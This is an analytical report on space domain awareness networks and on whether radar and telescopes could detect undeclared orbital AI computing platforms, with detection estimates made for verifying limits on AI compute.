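# Space domain awareness networks and the cataloguing of objects in Earth orbit

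## What is in orbit and what an undeclared computing platform would look like

Space domain awareness, which civil agencies mostly call space situational awareness, is the work of finding out what is in orbit around the Earth, where it is going and what it is doing. Armed forces, space agencies and companies do this with radars, telescopes and radio receivers, and list what they find in catalogues. Satellite operators rely on the catalogues to avoid collisions. Governments also use them to predict where falling debris will land and to watch each other's satellites. More than 14,000 satellites were in orbit earlier in 2026, according to *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026).

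Companies have begun to fit satellites with processors for artificial intelligence (AI), and they have filed plans for far more. Nobody designed the tracking networks with orbiting computers in mind. How much an observer could learn from them about an undeclared computing platform depends partly on the sensors and partly on the platform, which must be large enough to collect sunlight and get rid of heat.

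### Orbits, and which of them suit a computer

Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit (LEO), below about 2,000 km, where an orbit takes between 90 minutes and a little over two hours. Space stations, most imaging satellites and SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites are there. Medium Earth orbit, above LEO, mainly holds navigation satellites such as GPS, at around 20,000 km. A satellite in geostationary orbit (GEO), about 36,000 km above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot on the ground. Broadcasting and military communications satellites have used GEO for decades. There are few objects beyond GEO, out to the Moon and past it, and few sensors looking for them.

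The choice of instrument also depends on distance. The Netherlands Space Office's *SSA for Verification*, a feasibility study for the Dutch foreign ministry, describes radar as the natural tool for LEO and telescopes as the cheaper one for GEO. Radar is less suited to GEO because it has to illuminate its target, and the power this requires grows with the fourth power of the distance.

An operator would choose an orbit for a computing satellite mainly for its sunlight. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite can spend more than a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, where it must run on batteries or stop work. A sun-synchronous orbit can avoid most of this. It passes close to the poles, and the bulge at the Earth's equator turns its plane by about one degree a day, which keeps pace with the Sun. If the operator aligns the plane with the boundary between day and night (a "dawn-dusk" orbit),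 the solar arrays stay in sunlight for nearly the whole year. GEO also offers almost constant sunlight, but it costs more to reach and adds about a quarter of a second to every exchange with the ground.

### What it means to have found something

Surveillance and tracking are different jobs. In surveillance, as the Netherlands Space Office defines it, sensors sweep wide areas of space, often without a particular target, for new satellites, fragments of a break-up or unannounced launches. Tracking is the repeated measurement of an object whose rough orbit is already known, so that its predicted position stays accurate. A narrow-beam radar or a telescope with a small field of view can be very good at tracking but nearly useless for surveillance, because its operators need to be told where to point it. Surveillance therefore has to detect an undeclared platform before anyone can track it.

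American satellite tracking goes back to Project Space Track, which the US Air Force started at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. One of its founders, Eberhart Wahl, at first computed every orbit by hand on a mechanical calculator. By 1960 the project had about 150 cooperating sensors, including missile-warning radars, radio telescopes, satellite cameras and teams of amateur astronomers. Its early public lists of satellites filled less than a page. In July 1961 the Air Force turned the research project into an operational squadron within the tracking system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The US Space Force now publishes its catalogue on a website that keeps the project's name, Space-Track.org.

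Saying that a network "can see" a satellite may mean several things. The table lists them roughly in the order they happen.

| Rung | What somebody has achieved | What may still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | A sensor has registered the object at least once | Its orbit, and whether anyone can find it again |
| Tracked | Sensors return to it often enough to keep its orbit accurate | Which launch it came from |
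| Catalogued | The keeper of a catalogue has given it a permanent entry, normally after tying it to a launch | Whether outsiders will get to see its orbit |
| Published | The keeper has released the entry, usually with the orbit | Whether the name and owner in the entry are right |
| Identified | Someone has established which object it is and whose | What it can do |
| Characterized | Someone has measured its size, shape or mass, or worked out its function | What it is doing at the moment, and why |

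Tsyrulneva treats detection, tracking, identification and characterization as separate tasks. Cataloguing and publishing differ from these tasks because they depend on someone's decision as well as on sensor data.

An object can be tracked and identified without its orbit being published. In December 1960 the United States launched Discoverer 19, which carried an experiment for a planned missile-warning system called MIDAS. Space Track's staff knew what the satellite was, and their sensors could follow it without difficulty. But the Air Force had decided to classify the orbit, which kept it out of the public record and made every observation of the satellite secret. The Millstone Hill radar in Massachusetts had no secure telephone or teletypewriter, so one of its scientists handed the measurements to an Air Force lieutenant at midnight in the middle of Concord.

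The Netherlands Space Office takes the view that space situational awareness is good for establishing whether something happened in orbit, but that finding out why requires analysis that draws on other kinds of evidence. This is a serious limitation for a computing platform, because its orbit and radar echo don't show what most people would want to know, which is what it is computing and for whom.

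### Computing satellites flown and planned

In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a processor of the kind used in AI data centres. The Next Web called it the first high-powered chip of its type in orbit, with 100 times more computing power than had ever operated in space. The following month the company ran Google's language model Gemma on board and became the first to train a language model in orbit. One H100 draws at most about 700 W, which is very little by data-centre standards. Starcloud's next design is much larger, with a target of 200 kW, and the company had set its launch for October 2026.

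On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses commercial satellites, for permission to fly up to one million satellites as an orbital data centre. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), they would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up, in sun-synchronous orbits and in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, with different versions of the hardware at different altitudes. SpaceX's reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), gives a more exact example of 998,240 satellites between 686 and 1,002 km, almost exactly half of them sun-synchronous. The other half would pass through the Earth's shadow on most laps, so an observer who watched only the dawn-dusk orbits, assuming that a computer needing so much power must be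 there, could miss many such satellites.

The FCC approved the plan with conditions on 25 November 2026, as Boucher reported in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (2026). It was the first US authorization of a network meant to process data in orbit, according to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), and the licence requires SpaceX to have all one million satellites in orbit by 2040.

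SpaceX's network is called Starmind, and its first satellite is AI1. The company's page, *Starmind*, lists AI1 as 70 m wide and 20 m tall when unfolded, with an average of 120 kW for computing and a peak of 150 kW. The page also gives 70 kW per ton, which implies a mass of about two tons. TechSpot (2026) put the satellite's orbit at 600 km and reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared it with a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 servers, which is rated at 140 kW. The design has since grown. In October, Musk said AI1 would have more than 250 kW of solar arrays, which he estimated was about a fifth more than the International Space Station generates. Jin (2026), in *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*, also reported a span of over 75 m and first prototypes in early 2027.

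Chip makers are also taking part. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). Google has its own programme, Project Suncatcher, with the satellite company Planet Labs. In November, Jewett reported that Google had signed for a launch on New Glenn, Blue Origin's largest rocket (*Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026).

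These plans matter to anyone who wants to limit the computing power available for AI. Such a limit, whether in a law or a treaty, depends on counting chips or the electricity they use, and a count that covers only the ground would miss chips in orbit. One million satellites with AI1's average power would draw 120 GW, roughly a quarter of average electricity demand in the United States. SpaceX may never get near that figure, but even one hundredth of it would be 1.2 GW, as much as a very large data centre draws. Starcloud has already trained a model in orbit, though presumably a small one, so it would be hard to argue that orbiting processors are irrelevant to a limit on training.

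### Three meanings of "undeclared"

The simplest case is an object that nobody announced. A state that registers a space object has to supply its orbit and intended purpose. The Netherlands Space Office considers this information far less detailed than tracking data, but useful for establishing which state is responsible. If no state registers the object and no operator mentions it, only surveillance can reveal it. Discovery then depends on whether a sensor detects the platform, a network can keep track of it, and someone connects it with a launch.

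An owner might instead announce the satellite and give it a false or vague function, such as "communications" or "technology demonstration". Observers could then detect it easily, since it would have a name, a catalogue entry and perhaps a published orbit, but they would have few distinctive features for characterizing it. In remarks quoted by the Miami Herald, Musk described an AI satellite as essentially a lot of solar cells and a radiator, plus some laser links. It needs no telescope or large antenna, the parts that tend to identify a spy satellite or a relay. It may also emit little radio for a ground receiver to pick up. SpaceX told the FCC that its satellites would communicate almost entirely by laser and keep radio as a limited backup.

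The hardest case is probably an openly declared computing satellite with more capacity than its owner admits. SpaceX is unusually open about its satellites' locations, publishing precise orbit predictions for all of them on Space-Track.org and sharing new ones about every hour, but these do not show what is inside the satellites. AI1's array went from 150 kW to more than 250 kW between June and October 2026 under the same name. Musk announced the change, but an operator who kept it secret would not have to alter any catalogue entry. SpaceX also advertises an architecture that takes computing modules from any supplier. While a larger array changes the outside of the satellite, a newer chip that does more work per watt might change nothing that a telescope or radar could detect.

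### Three reference platforms

A platform's power largely determines its size, and three cases cover the range. A small platform that draws 1 kW of electricity could run about one H100 and is close to what Starcloud has flown. A medium one draws 100 kW, somewhat less than AI1. A large one that draws 10 MW could run about 70 of the server racks in Musk's comparison, and nobody has flown anything like it.

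Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 W per square metre. Good space solar cells convert around 30 percent of it, and gaps between the cells, wiring and ageing reduce the output further, so 300 W per square metre of solar array is a reasonable working figure. At that output, the three platforms would need arrays of about 3.3, 330 and 33,000 square metres. Quartz (2026) reported 250 W per square metre for AI1, which would make each array a fifth larger. Better cells would shrink the arrays, but even one that converted all the sunlight into electricity would have to cover 74 square metres to supply the medium platform.

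A processor turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which a satellite in a vacuum can lose only by radiating it as infrared. Each square metre of a surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴) and ε is the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good radiator coating. At 300 K (27 °C), one face radiates about 413 W per square metre, so a flat panel radiating from both faces loses about 830 W per square metre of panel. The three platforms therefore need at least 1.2, 120 and 12,000 square metres of radiator panel.

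| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 1 kW | 100 kW | 10 MW |
| Solar array, at 300 W per square metre | 3.3 m² | 330 m² | 33,000 m² |
| Side of a square array of that area | 1.8 m | 18 m | 180 m |
| Radiator, two-sided at 300 K | 1.2 m² | 120 m² | 12,000 m² |

The radiator areas are minimums for that temperature, because a real panel also absorbs some heat. In a low orbit, the Earth's infrared radiation adds roughly 100 W to each square metre of a vertical panel, which increases the area needed by about 15 percent. Running the radiator hotter reduces the area needed. Space Daily's *When SpaceX described a million AI data-center satellites* (2026) reports that AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiator for its 120 to 150 kW. That is between 1,100 and 1,400 W per square metre, well above 830. If the 110 square metres refers to panels that radiate from both sides,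 they would have to run at about 320 to 340 K, or very roughly 50 to 65 °C, which seems feasible with liquid cooling. At 340 K, the medium platform would need only 73 square metres instead of 120.

The solar array is the largest part of the platform and is harder to shrink than the radiators. A nuclear reactor would replace it, but reactors produce more waste heat than electricity, so the radiators would have to be larger.

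Mass is less certain. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kW per ton, the medium platform would weigh about 1.4 tons. The large one would weigh about 140 tons and would probably need several launches and assembly in orbit. The same ratio can't be used to estimate the small platform's mass, because a satellite's structure, electronics and thrusters do not shrink in proportion to its power.

The large platform could be split into many satellites, and SpaceX's own plan suggests that it would be. About 83 satellites with AI1's average power would supply the same 10 MW, and each would look roughly like the medium platform to a radar or telescope. Ten thousand small ones would also supply it. Each would have an array about the size of a large double bed, which is unremarkable for a satellite, but the operator would have to explain ten thousand objects. Splitting the platform up makes each piece harder to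 tell from ordinary traffic, and observers would have to work out which satellites belong together before they could add up the total power.

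## Finding objects by radar

Radar is the main instrument for finding objects in low orbit, and it works at night, through cloud and when the target is in the Earth's shadow. A transmitter sends out radio waves, an object in the beam reflects a small part of them, and a receiver detects the echo if it stands out from the noise.

### The radar equation

A transmitter that radiated Pₜ watts equally in every direction would spread them over a sphere of area 4πR² at distance R. An antenna concentrates the power into a beam instead, which multiplies it in that direction by a factor Gₜ, the antenna's gain. An object in the beam therefore receives PₜGₜ/(4πR²) watts per square metre. It returns an echo as if it collected the waves over an area σ, its radar cross-section, and sent them out again in all directions. (This σ is unrelated to the Stefan–Boltzmann constant.) The echo spreads over another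 sphere of area 4πR² on its way back, and the receiving antenna collects whatever falls on its effective area, Aᵣ. The received power is

Pᵣ = PₜGₜσAᵣ / ((4π)²R⁴)

The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of the distance to the object, because the waves weaken with the square of the distance on the way out and again on the way back. At twice the distance, the echo from the same object is one sixteenth as strong.

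The receiver also produces noise. If the radar adds up the echo for t seconds, the ratio of signal to noise is Pᵣt/(kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the receiver's noise temperature. Operators set a detection threshold, often around 20 times the noise, because a lower one would produce too many false alarms. The ratio can change even within one pass of a single satellite, as the satellite rotates and its angle to the radar shifts (Pechkis, Pacheco and Botting, *Statistical Approach to the Operational Testing of Space Fence*, 2015). A radar with a detection limit of "10 cm" therefore detects objects of that size often enough to be useful, but it will sometimes miss larger ones.

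A metal sphere 10 cm across has a cross-section (the area of its outline) of about 0.0079 square metres. Suppose a radar can just detect that sphere at 1,000 km. A satellite in GEO is 36 times as far away, and echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the satellite's cross-section would have to be 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, times as large to return the same echo. That is about 13,000 square metres, the cross-section of a sphere 130 m across.

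More power, larger antennas or a longer integration time can make up the difference. If a thousandth of a second of echo is enough at 1,000 km, the original 10 cm sphere would take 28 minutes at 36,000 km. Long integration is easier in GEO because a satellite there hardly moves across the sky, but the radar still has to correct for the remaining motion to within a fraction of a wavelength. Searching this way is also very slow, because each direction takes 28 minutes.

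### Radar fences

A radar fence can detect objects without knowing in advance where they are. It transmits a thin, wide fan of radio energy that stays in a fixed position above the site. An orbit's plane stays almost fixed in space while the Earth turns underneath, so the site passes below each plane twice a day, once where the satellites are heading north and once where they are heading south. Any object that crosses the fan and reflects strongly enough will produce a detection, whether or not its owner has announced it.

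The United States ran a fence of this kind from 1961 to 2013. Its main transmitter, at Lake Kickapoo in Texas, had an antenna array two miles long. The replacement, Space Fence, did not enter service until 27 March 2020, so the country had no dedicated fence for more than six years.

Space Fence is on Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, 9 degrees north of the equator, and its operators work in Huntsville, Alabama. It uses S-band, which covers frequencies of 2 to 4 GHz and wavelengths of 7.5 to 15 cm. eoPortal's *Space Fence*, which relies mostly on figures from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, describes a radar fan wider than the continental United States. When an object crosses the fan, the software compares the measurements with the catalogue. If they match a known object, the radar soon stops tracking it. If they don't, the radar follows the object across its whole field of view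 to estimate the orbit more accurately and predicts when the object will return. Operators can also set up a "micro-fence", a small extra search volume around an orbit of interest, while the main fan keeps running.

Testing such a radar is difficult because no other sensor can confirm most of the small objects it finds. There were no purpose-made test spheres in orbit smaller than 10 cm, which was roughly the limit of the older radars. Pechkis and colleagues suggested using drops of sodium–potassium coolant that had leaked from the reactors of old Soviet radar satellites, because the drops are probably round and only a few centimetres across.

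The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reported in *FY20 Air Force Programs* that Space Fence could track objects "roughly the size of a cherry" in LEO, but that a single site lacked the power to keep track of all of them. Testers also found that the settings for operator-directed detection and tracking worked poorly for small cube-shaped satellites because their cross-sections varied more than the designers had expected. DOT&E recommended a change and a retest. DOT&E's earlier *FY19 Air Force Programs* (2020) found that the radar met its accuracy requirements in LEO but was less accurate for some objects in medium and geostationary orbits.

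Coverage depends on the height and tilt of the orbit. The designers define "assured coverage" as at least one chance to detect an object in a circular orbit each time the Earth's rotation carries the fence through the object's orbital plane. The Kwajalein site provides this down to 800 km. A second site in Australia would have lowered the limit to 550 km, but the United States never funded it. Douglas Loverro, a former Pentagon space official, said in 2019 that the military's priority had moved from managing traffic to detecting attacks, and that the latter needed only one fence in low orbit. Satellites below 800 km still cross the fan often, but it is narrower there and some pass beyond its ends.

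An orbit's inclination is its tilt to the equator, and it sets the highest latitude the satellite can reach. In a simulation of Space Fence, the radar on Kwajalein found few objects with very low inclinations because their orbits never went far enough north to cross its fan. The results were encouraging for nearly everything else in LEO. Lockheed Martin, the radar's manufacturer, simulated more than 150,000 objects, some only 1 cm across, and in five days the radar found 51,227 that were missing from its starting catalogue. It detected each of these at least twice and linked the detections correctly. The model was the manufacturer's own, and DOT&E's finding about small objects is a reason to discount the results, though less so for anything as large as a computing platform.

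Space Fence was still in testing in March 2019 when India destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of about 300 km. The radar automatically issued a break-up alert, labelled the fragments as unknown and predicted when they would next cross its field of view. The operators then added a more sensitive search volume ahead of the main fan to get longer tracks at low altitude. They had the advantage that the satellite was a known object with a predictable next crossing.

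#### GRAVES

France's fence, GRAVES, entered service in December 2005. It transmits continuously from a site near Dijon, and its receiver is 364 km to the south so that the outgoing signal doesn't drown out the echoes, according to Radartutorial's *Graves*. The signal is at 143.05 MHz, in the VHF band, with a wavelength of 2.1 m. A continuous pure tone has no pulses to time, so GRAVES can't measure distance. It measures each object's direction, and uses the shift in the echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching or receding. With enough of these measurements, software can work out an orbit.

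*GRAVES*, a 2005 paper by the radar's designers, Michal, Eglizeaud and Bouchard, states that the system had to detect every satellite at altitudes up to 1,000 km within 24 hours, using a single radar in mainland France. The hardest satellites to detect were those that complete a whole number of orbits per day. A satellite that completes exactly 16, at roughly 300 km, repeats the same path over the ground every day, so if it misses the radar one day, it will keep missing it. The designers calculated that a beam would have to point as low as 11.3 degrees above the horizon to detect all such satellites.

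This took a lot of power, because the power a radar needs rises with the fourth power of its range. A beam at that angle has to reach 2,664 km to cover satellites at 1,000 km altitude, but only 1,133 km to cover the ones that make 16 laps. The shorter reach needs 3.3 percent of the power, or (1,133/2,664)⁴. Three beams at different angles, each reaching only as far as it needed to, would have used about 19 percent of the power of the single long one. The finished radar is a compromise that was easier to build. It sweeps wide beams across the southern half of the sky about every 20 seconds, and 100 antennas receive signals from all the illuminated directions at once.

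The long wavelength keeps the transmitters cheap but makes small objects very hard to detect, because an object's echo weakens sharply once its circumference is well below the wavelength. At GRAVES's frequency, a 10 cm sphere has a radar cross-section about 220 times smaller than its physical cross-section. In a trial in late 2004, GRAVES detected more than 2,300 objects, few of them debris. Muller (2017), in *GRAVES Space Surveillance System*, puts its limit at minisatellites, usually defined as satellites of 100 to 500 kg, at 1,000 km and at inclinations above 35 degrees. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory that built the radar, reported in *GRAVES, the 1st European space surveillance system* (2019) that it was following more than 3,000 objects a day between 400 and 1,000 km. ONERA was renovating the radar to last until 2030 and had designed a successor that would use a higher frequency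 to detect smaller satellites.

French officials told SpaceNews that the GRAVES radar had detected 20 to 30 satellites in low orbit whose orbits the US had kept out of its public catalogue. They concluded that most were American reconnaissance satellites. GRAVES builds its catalogue from its own measurements, so omitting an orbit from the American catalogue did not hide it from the French. This is good evidence that a modest radar fence can find large undeclared satellites, but weaker evidence that it can find small ones.

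### Radars that follow known objects

A phased array is an antenna made of many small elements. A computer can move the beam almost instantly, without moving the antenna, by adjusting the timing of the signal at each element. Space Fence is a phased array, but most others spend much of their time pointing narrow beams at objects whose orbits are already known. The classic American example is the AN/FPS-85, a UHF radar from the 1960s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, although it also searches part of the sky for new objects.

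A radar fence has to spread its energy across its whole fan-shaped beam, including the empty parts. A steered radar uses its power more efficiently because it can keep its beam on one object for as long as necessary. But its operators need a prediction of where to look, so it is better at maintaining custody (knowing an orbit well enough to find the object again without a new search) than at finding new objects.

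LeoLabs, an American company, sells tracking data from its own radars. The brochure LeoLabs' *A Global Radar Network for Persistent Orbital Intelligence* divides them into four classes:

| Class | Band | Sites | Smallest debris it is meant to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Mostly S-band | Australia, Azores, Costa Rica, New Zealand, Texas; Argentina in development | 10 cm |
| Seeker | UHF | Arizona | 10 cm |
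| Scout | S-band | Transportable; first one in the Indo-Pacific | 10 cm |
| Ranger | S-band | In development | 2 cm |

A radar often has several objects in its field of view at once, so scheduling software decides which to follow and for how long. LeoLabs credits this software with a 40 percent increase in how often it tracks objects. The company advertises up to 13 revisits a day, with data available within two minutes. Two observations a day from a radar fence are enough to keep the record of an ordinary orbit current, but more frequent observations leave a maneuvering satellite less time to move away from its predicted position.

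LeoLabs is also moving into discovering new objects. Seeker has a wider field of view and more power than Tracker, and LeoLabs says the radar's jobs include searching for foreign launches. Scout-S, the first fielded version of the mobile radar, fits in a standard shipping container. Via Satellite's *LeoLabs Deploys First Mobile Tracking Radar* (2026) reported in June that the radar had begun observing satellites within hours of being switched on. It tracked Chinese Yaogan reconnaissance satellites between 800 and 1,000 km, kept custody of China's spaceplane and detected an object as low as 230 km. These targets were mostly well known, so the observations show that the radar works but not how well it would find an unreported object. Its mobility may matter more, because LeoLabs could put one where the fixed sites have a gap in coverage.

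### Reaching geostationary orbit

The Deep-space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC) is an American, British and Australian project to track satellites in GEO by radar, in daylight and in any weather. Tanter (2025), in *Deep-Space Advanced Radar Capability [DARC]*, describes how each site combines many large dishes so that they work as one radar. If N identical dishes transmit in step, they send out N times the power in a beam N times as concentrated, so the power reaching the target grows with N². Using M receiving dishes instead of one multiplies the collected echo by M. Ten of each would therefore produce 1,000 times the signal of a single pair. Because the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, they would reach only 5.6 times as far. An object in GEO, about 36,000 km away, returns an echo about 1.7 million times weaker than it would at 1,000 km, so the dishes also need to be large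 and the integration times long.

Only the Australian site is running. Northrop Grumman finished building it in December 2024, and in tests the radar tracked several small moving objects at geostationary distance, according to *US Space Force's new deep space radar tracks multiple satellites*. US Space Command has had early use of the radar since September 2025, with operators working from Eglin (U.S. Space Force, *New Deep Space Radar Capability Employed Early*). Formal acceptance should follow in early 2027. The audit office of the US Congress reported that the radar's software was still immature and that the contractor had underestimated the work of integrating the system (GAO, 2026).

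The UK Ministry of Defence wants to install 27 antennas at Cawdor Barracks in Pembrokeshire, Wales. It applied for planning permission in April 2026, and in July the Welsh Ministers took the decision away from the county council, according to the ministry's *Deep Space Advanced Radar Capability (DARC)*. At the end of November, campaigners were still pressing the council to object formally (Sinclair, 2026, *Councillors urged to oppose controversial space radar plans amid public backlash*). Construction is due to start in April 2027 if the ministers approve it.

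The preferred American site is Lake Kickapoo, where the old fence had its transmitter. The U.S. Space Force plans to start construction in 2027 and accept the radar in 2030. In July, GAO reported that cost growth at the Australian site had delayed the start of construction at the American one by 10 months. The Space Force disputed this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Deep-Space Radar on Track Despite Early Construction Delays, Space Force Says*. GAO expected all three sites to be running by December 2032. The more recent target of 2030, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Taps Texas Site for New Deep Space Radar* (2026), still depends on approvals in Wales and Texas.

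Until then, DARC can cover less than half of the geostationary ring, because the rest is always below Australia's horizon. The Space Force says DARC is more sensitive to small objects than existing ground telescopes, but it hasn't published a minimum size. Public figures are therefore not enough to determine whether DARC would detect the small reference platform in GEO.

### The three platforms in low orbit

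Detection is much less doubtful in LEO. Estimating an object's size from its echo is difficult, partly because a flat panel reflects strongly in one direction and weakly in most others. For a rough test of detection, we assume that each platform's radar cross-section is only a tenth of the area of its solar array. The table compares the platforms with the 10 cm sphere and gives the maximum distance at which the radar from the earlier example could detect them.

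| | Small (1 kW) | Medium (100 kW) | Large (10 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed radar cross-section | 0.33 m² | 33 m² | 3,300 m² |
| Echo compared with a 10 cm sphere | 42 times | 4,200 times | 420,000 times |
| Maximum detection distance | 2,500 km | 8,000 km | 25,000 km |

All three platforms are well above the threshold at 1,000 km. To get below it, the owner of the medium platform would have to cut the platform's echo more than 4,000-fold towards every radar it passed. The small platform would need a cut of about 40-fold, which might be possible with careful shaping, although the array still has to face the Sun and would sometimes reflect strongly towards a radar. The small platform is also near the size at which detection by GRAVES starts to become less reliable.

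An operator looking for a delay would do better to choose an orbit that crosses the fences rarely or never. For a platform large enough to produce a clear echo, the published coverage looks like this:

| Orbit | Space Fence | GRAVES |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-synchronous, 800 to 1,000 km | Two assured chances a day | Within 24 hours |
| Sun-synchronous, 500 to 800 km | Most days, but not assured | Within 24 hours |
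| Inclination 30 degrees, 500 to 800 km | Most days, but not assured | Outside its coverage |
| Any inclination, below 400 km | Can miss for several days | Below its stated range |
| Inclination well below 9 degrees | Never crosses the fan | Outside its coverage |

The dawn-dusk orbits that best suit a computer in space are among the worst for avoiding detection, because they cross both radar fences, GRAVES and Space Fence. Half of SpaceX's proposed satellites would be in orbits inclined at 30 degrees, which Space Fence covers but GRAVES doesn't.

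Early requirements for Space Fence, which had the fan reaching 60 degrees to either side of the vertical, allow a rough estimate of the likely delay below 800 km. A fan of that width spans about 15 degrees of longitude at 600 km and 8 degrees at 300 km, while the Earth turns 23 or 24 degrees during each orbit. Each time its orbital plane passed over the site, a satellite would therefore have about a 63 percent chance of crossing the fan at 600 km and about a 37 percent chance at 300 km. With two opportunities a day, the chance of at least one crossing within 24 hours would be about 86 percent at 600 km and 60 percent at 300 km. These figures are only a guide because the final fan has a different shape. Confirming the orbit takes a second crossing, which would typically add half a day to a few days.

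An operator could try to avoid the radar at Kwajalein by choosing an orbit that repeats its ground track daily and always misses it. In principle, an orbit at roughly 570 km, with fifteen laps a day, would allow this. The satellite would need regular thruster firings to stop its orbit drifting, and if the orbit is sun-synchronous, it would still have to avoid GRAVES, whose designers planned for this case. Air drag also becomes a problem at 300 km. The medium platform would lose tens of kilometres of altitude a day without thrust if its array faced the direction of travel. Drag is much lower in a dawn-dusk orbit because the array flies edge-on.

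Near-equatorial orbits leave the largest gap, because neither fence would detect the platform there. However, the platform would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, and reaching that orbit from most launch sites takes a lot of propellant. From Cape Canaveral, at 28.5 degrees north, lowering the inclination to 9 degrees once in orbit takes a change in velocity of about 2.6 km/s, roughly a third of orbital speed. A launch from French Guiana, at 5 degrees north, avoids most of that change. The platform would still rise above Kwajalein's southern horizon, and LeoLabs advertises equatorial coverage, so a steered radar could follow it once someone knew where to look.

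## Finding objects by reflected sunlight

A telescope detects a satellite by its reflected sunlight. The Sun is so far away that it lights a satellite at 36,000 km as strongly as one at 500 km. The signal therefore weakens only between the satellite and the observer, with the square of that distance. A satellite in GEO appears about 1,300 times fainter than the same satellite at 1,000 km, while its radar echo is 1.7 million times weaker. The U.S. Space Force describes ground-based optical sensors as vital for detecting and tracking objects above 10,000 km.

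Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, on a scale where a larger number means a fainter object. A difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness, so one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5. Under a dark sky, the naked eye can see objects down to about magnitude 6, and ordinary binoculars extend this to about 9.

### How bright a platform would be

Take a flat plate with a matt surface and an area A, facing the Sun. If sunlight delivers F watts per square metre, the plate intercepts FA watts and reflects rFA, where r is its reflectivity. A matt surface scatters this light over the whole hemisphere in front of it, most strongly straight ahead, where an observer at distance R receives rFA/(πR²) watts per square metre. The Sun itself delivers F and has a magnitude of -26.7. Comparing the two gives the plate's magnitude:

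m = -26.7 - 2.5 log₁₀(rA / πR²)

Solar cells are designed to absorb light, so 0.1 is a reasonable value for r. With that value, the small reference platform's array of 3.3 square metres would be about magnitude 13.5 at geostationary distance. Each hundredfold increase in area makes the array five magnitudes brighter, so the medium platform would be at 8.5 and the large one at 3.5. Anyone under a dark sky could see the large platform without a telescope, as a star that stayed still while the others moved past it. The medium one would be visible through binoculars.

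The formula assumes that the plate faces both the Sun and the observer. A tilted plate's brightness is the formula's value multiplied by the cosine of its tilt away from the Sun and the cosine of its tilt away from the observer. An array in GEO that follows the Sun directly faces the Earth only around local midnight at the point below it. Four hours earlier or later, it is turned 60 degrees away from the Earth and is half as bright, and at six in the evening it is edge-on.

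Real arrays also differ from a matt plate because smooth glass covers the cells, and much of the light they don't absorb is reflected as if by a mirror. Since the Sun looks half a degree wide, a perfectly flat mirror reflects sunlight into a cone half a degree wide. A mirror with the same reflectivity as the matt plate would look about 46,000 times brighter (11.7 magnitudes) from inside the cone, and black from anywhere else. The cone covers only about one part in 90,000 of the directions in front of the array, so an observer will usually see less light than the formula predicts, mostly from the frame, the wiring and the satellite's body, and will occasionally see a flash.

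In GEO, the flash from a perfectly flat array would last about two minutes, because the direction from the satellite to the observer turns 15 degrees an hour relative to the Sun. Real panels are slightly warped and misaligned, which makes the flash longer and weaker. Most geostationary satellites turn their arrays around a single north-south axis and can't follow the Sun's seasonal movement, so their reflections cross the Earth only in the weeks around the equinoxes. An array that pointed exactly at the Sun all year would reflect sunlight straight back and never flash at the ground.

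Measurements in low orbit show roughly how far off the formula can be. In *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026) recorded about 25,000 tracks of 5,118 satellites in late 2024, down to magnitude 9. They compared the satellites' brightness with a limit recommended by a centre of the International Astronomical Union, which is magnitude 7 for satellites at 550 km or below and slightly fainter for higher ones. Starlink satellites were brighter than the limit on only about a quarter of their possible passes. Yet the formula gives magnitude 2.5 for a 20-square-metre plate seen from 550 km, and Starlink arrays are larger. On most passes, then, the satellites were at least 60 times fainter than the formula predicts.

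Some of that difference comes from distance and viewing angle, because few passes go directly overhead with the array facing the observer. Satellite design also affects brightness. OneWeb satellites exceeded the limit on only about one pass in 20, while China's Guowang satellites did so on more than half. Rayworth and colleagues take OneWeb's result as evidence that operators can dim their satellites effectively with current technology. The owner of an undeclared platform could use the same methods to dim it.

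### When telescopes can't observe

The need for a dark sky restricts ground telescopes more than the size of their mirrors does. Ackermann, Kiziah and colleagues (2015), in *A Systematic Examination of Ground-Based and Space-Based Approaches to Optical Detection*, assumed that the Sun must be at least 22.5 degrees below the horizon and the satellite at least 20 degrees above it. On those assumptions, a geostationary satellite is out of reach of every ground telescope for six or seven hours a day, centred on noon at the place below it, because everywhere that has the satellite high enough in the sky is then in daylight or twilight. Ackermann and colleagues calculated that GEODSS, the main American telescope network, would typically have a gap of 13 hours between the last observation on one night and the first on the next, and 17 hours at worst, even with clear skies. Some telescopes can now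 follow bright satellites by day, but a radar such as DARC does not need a dark sky.

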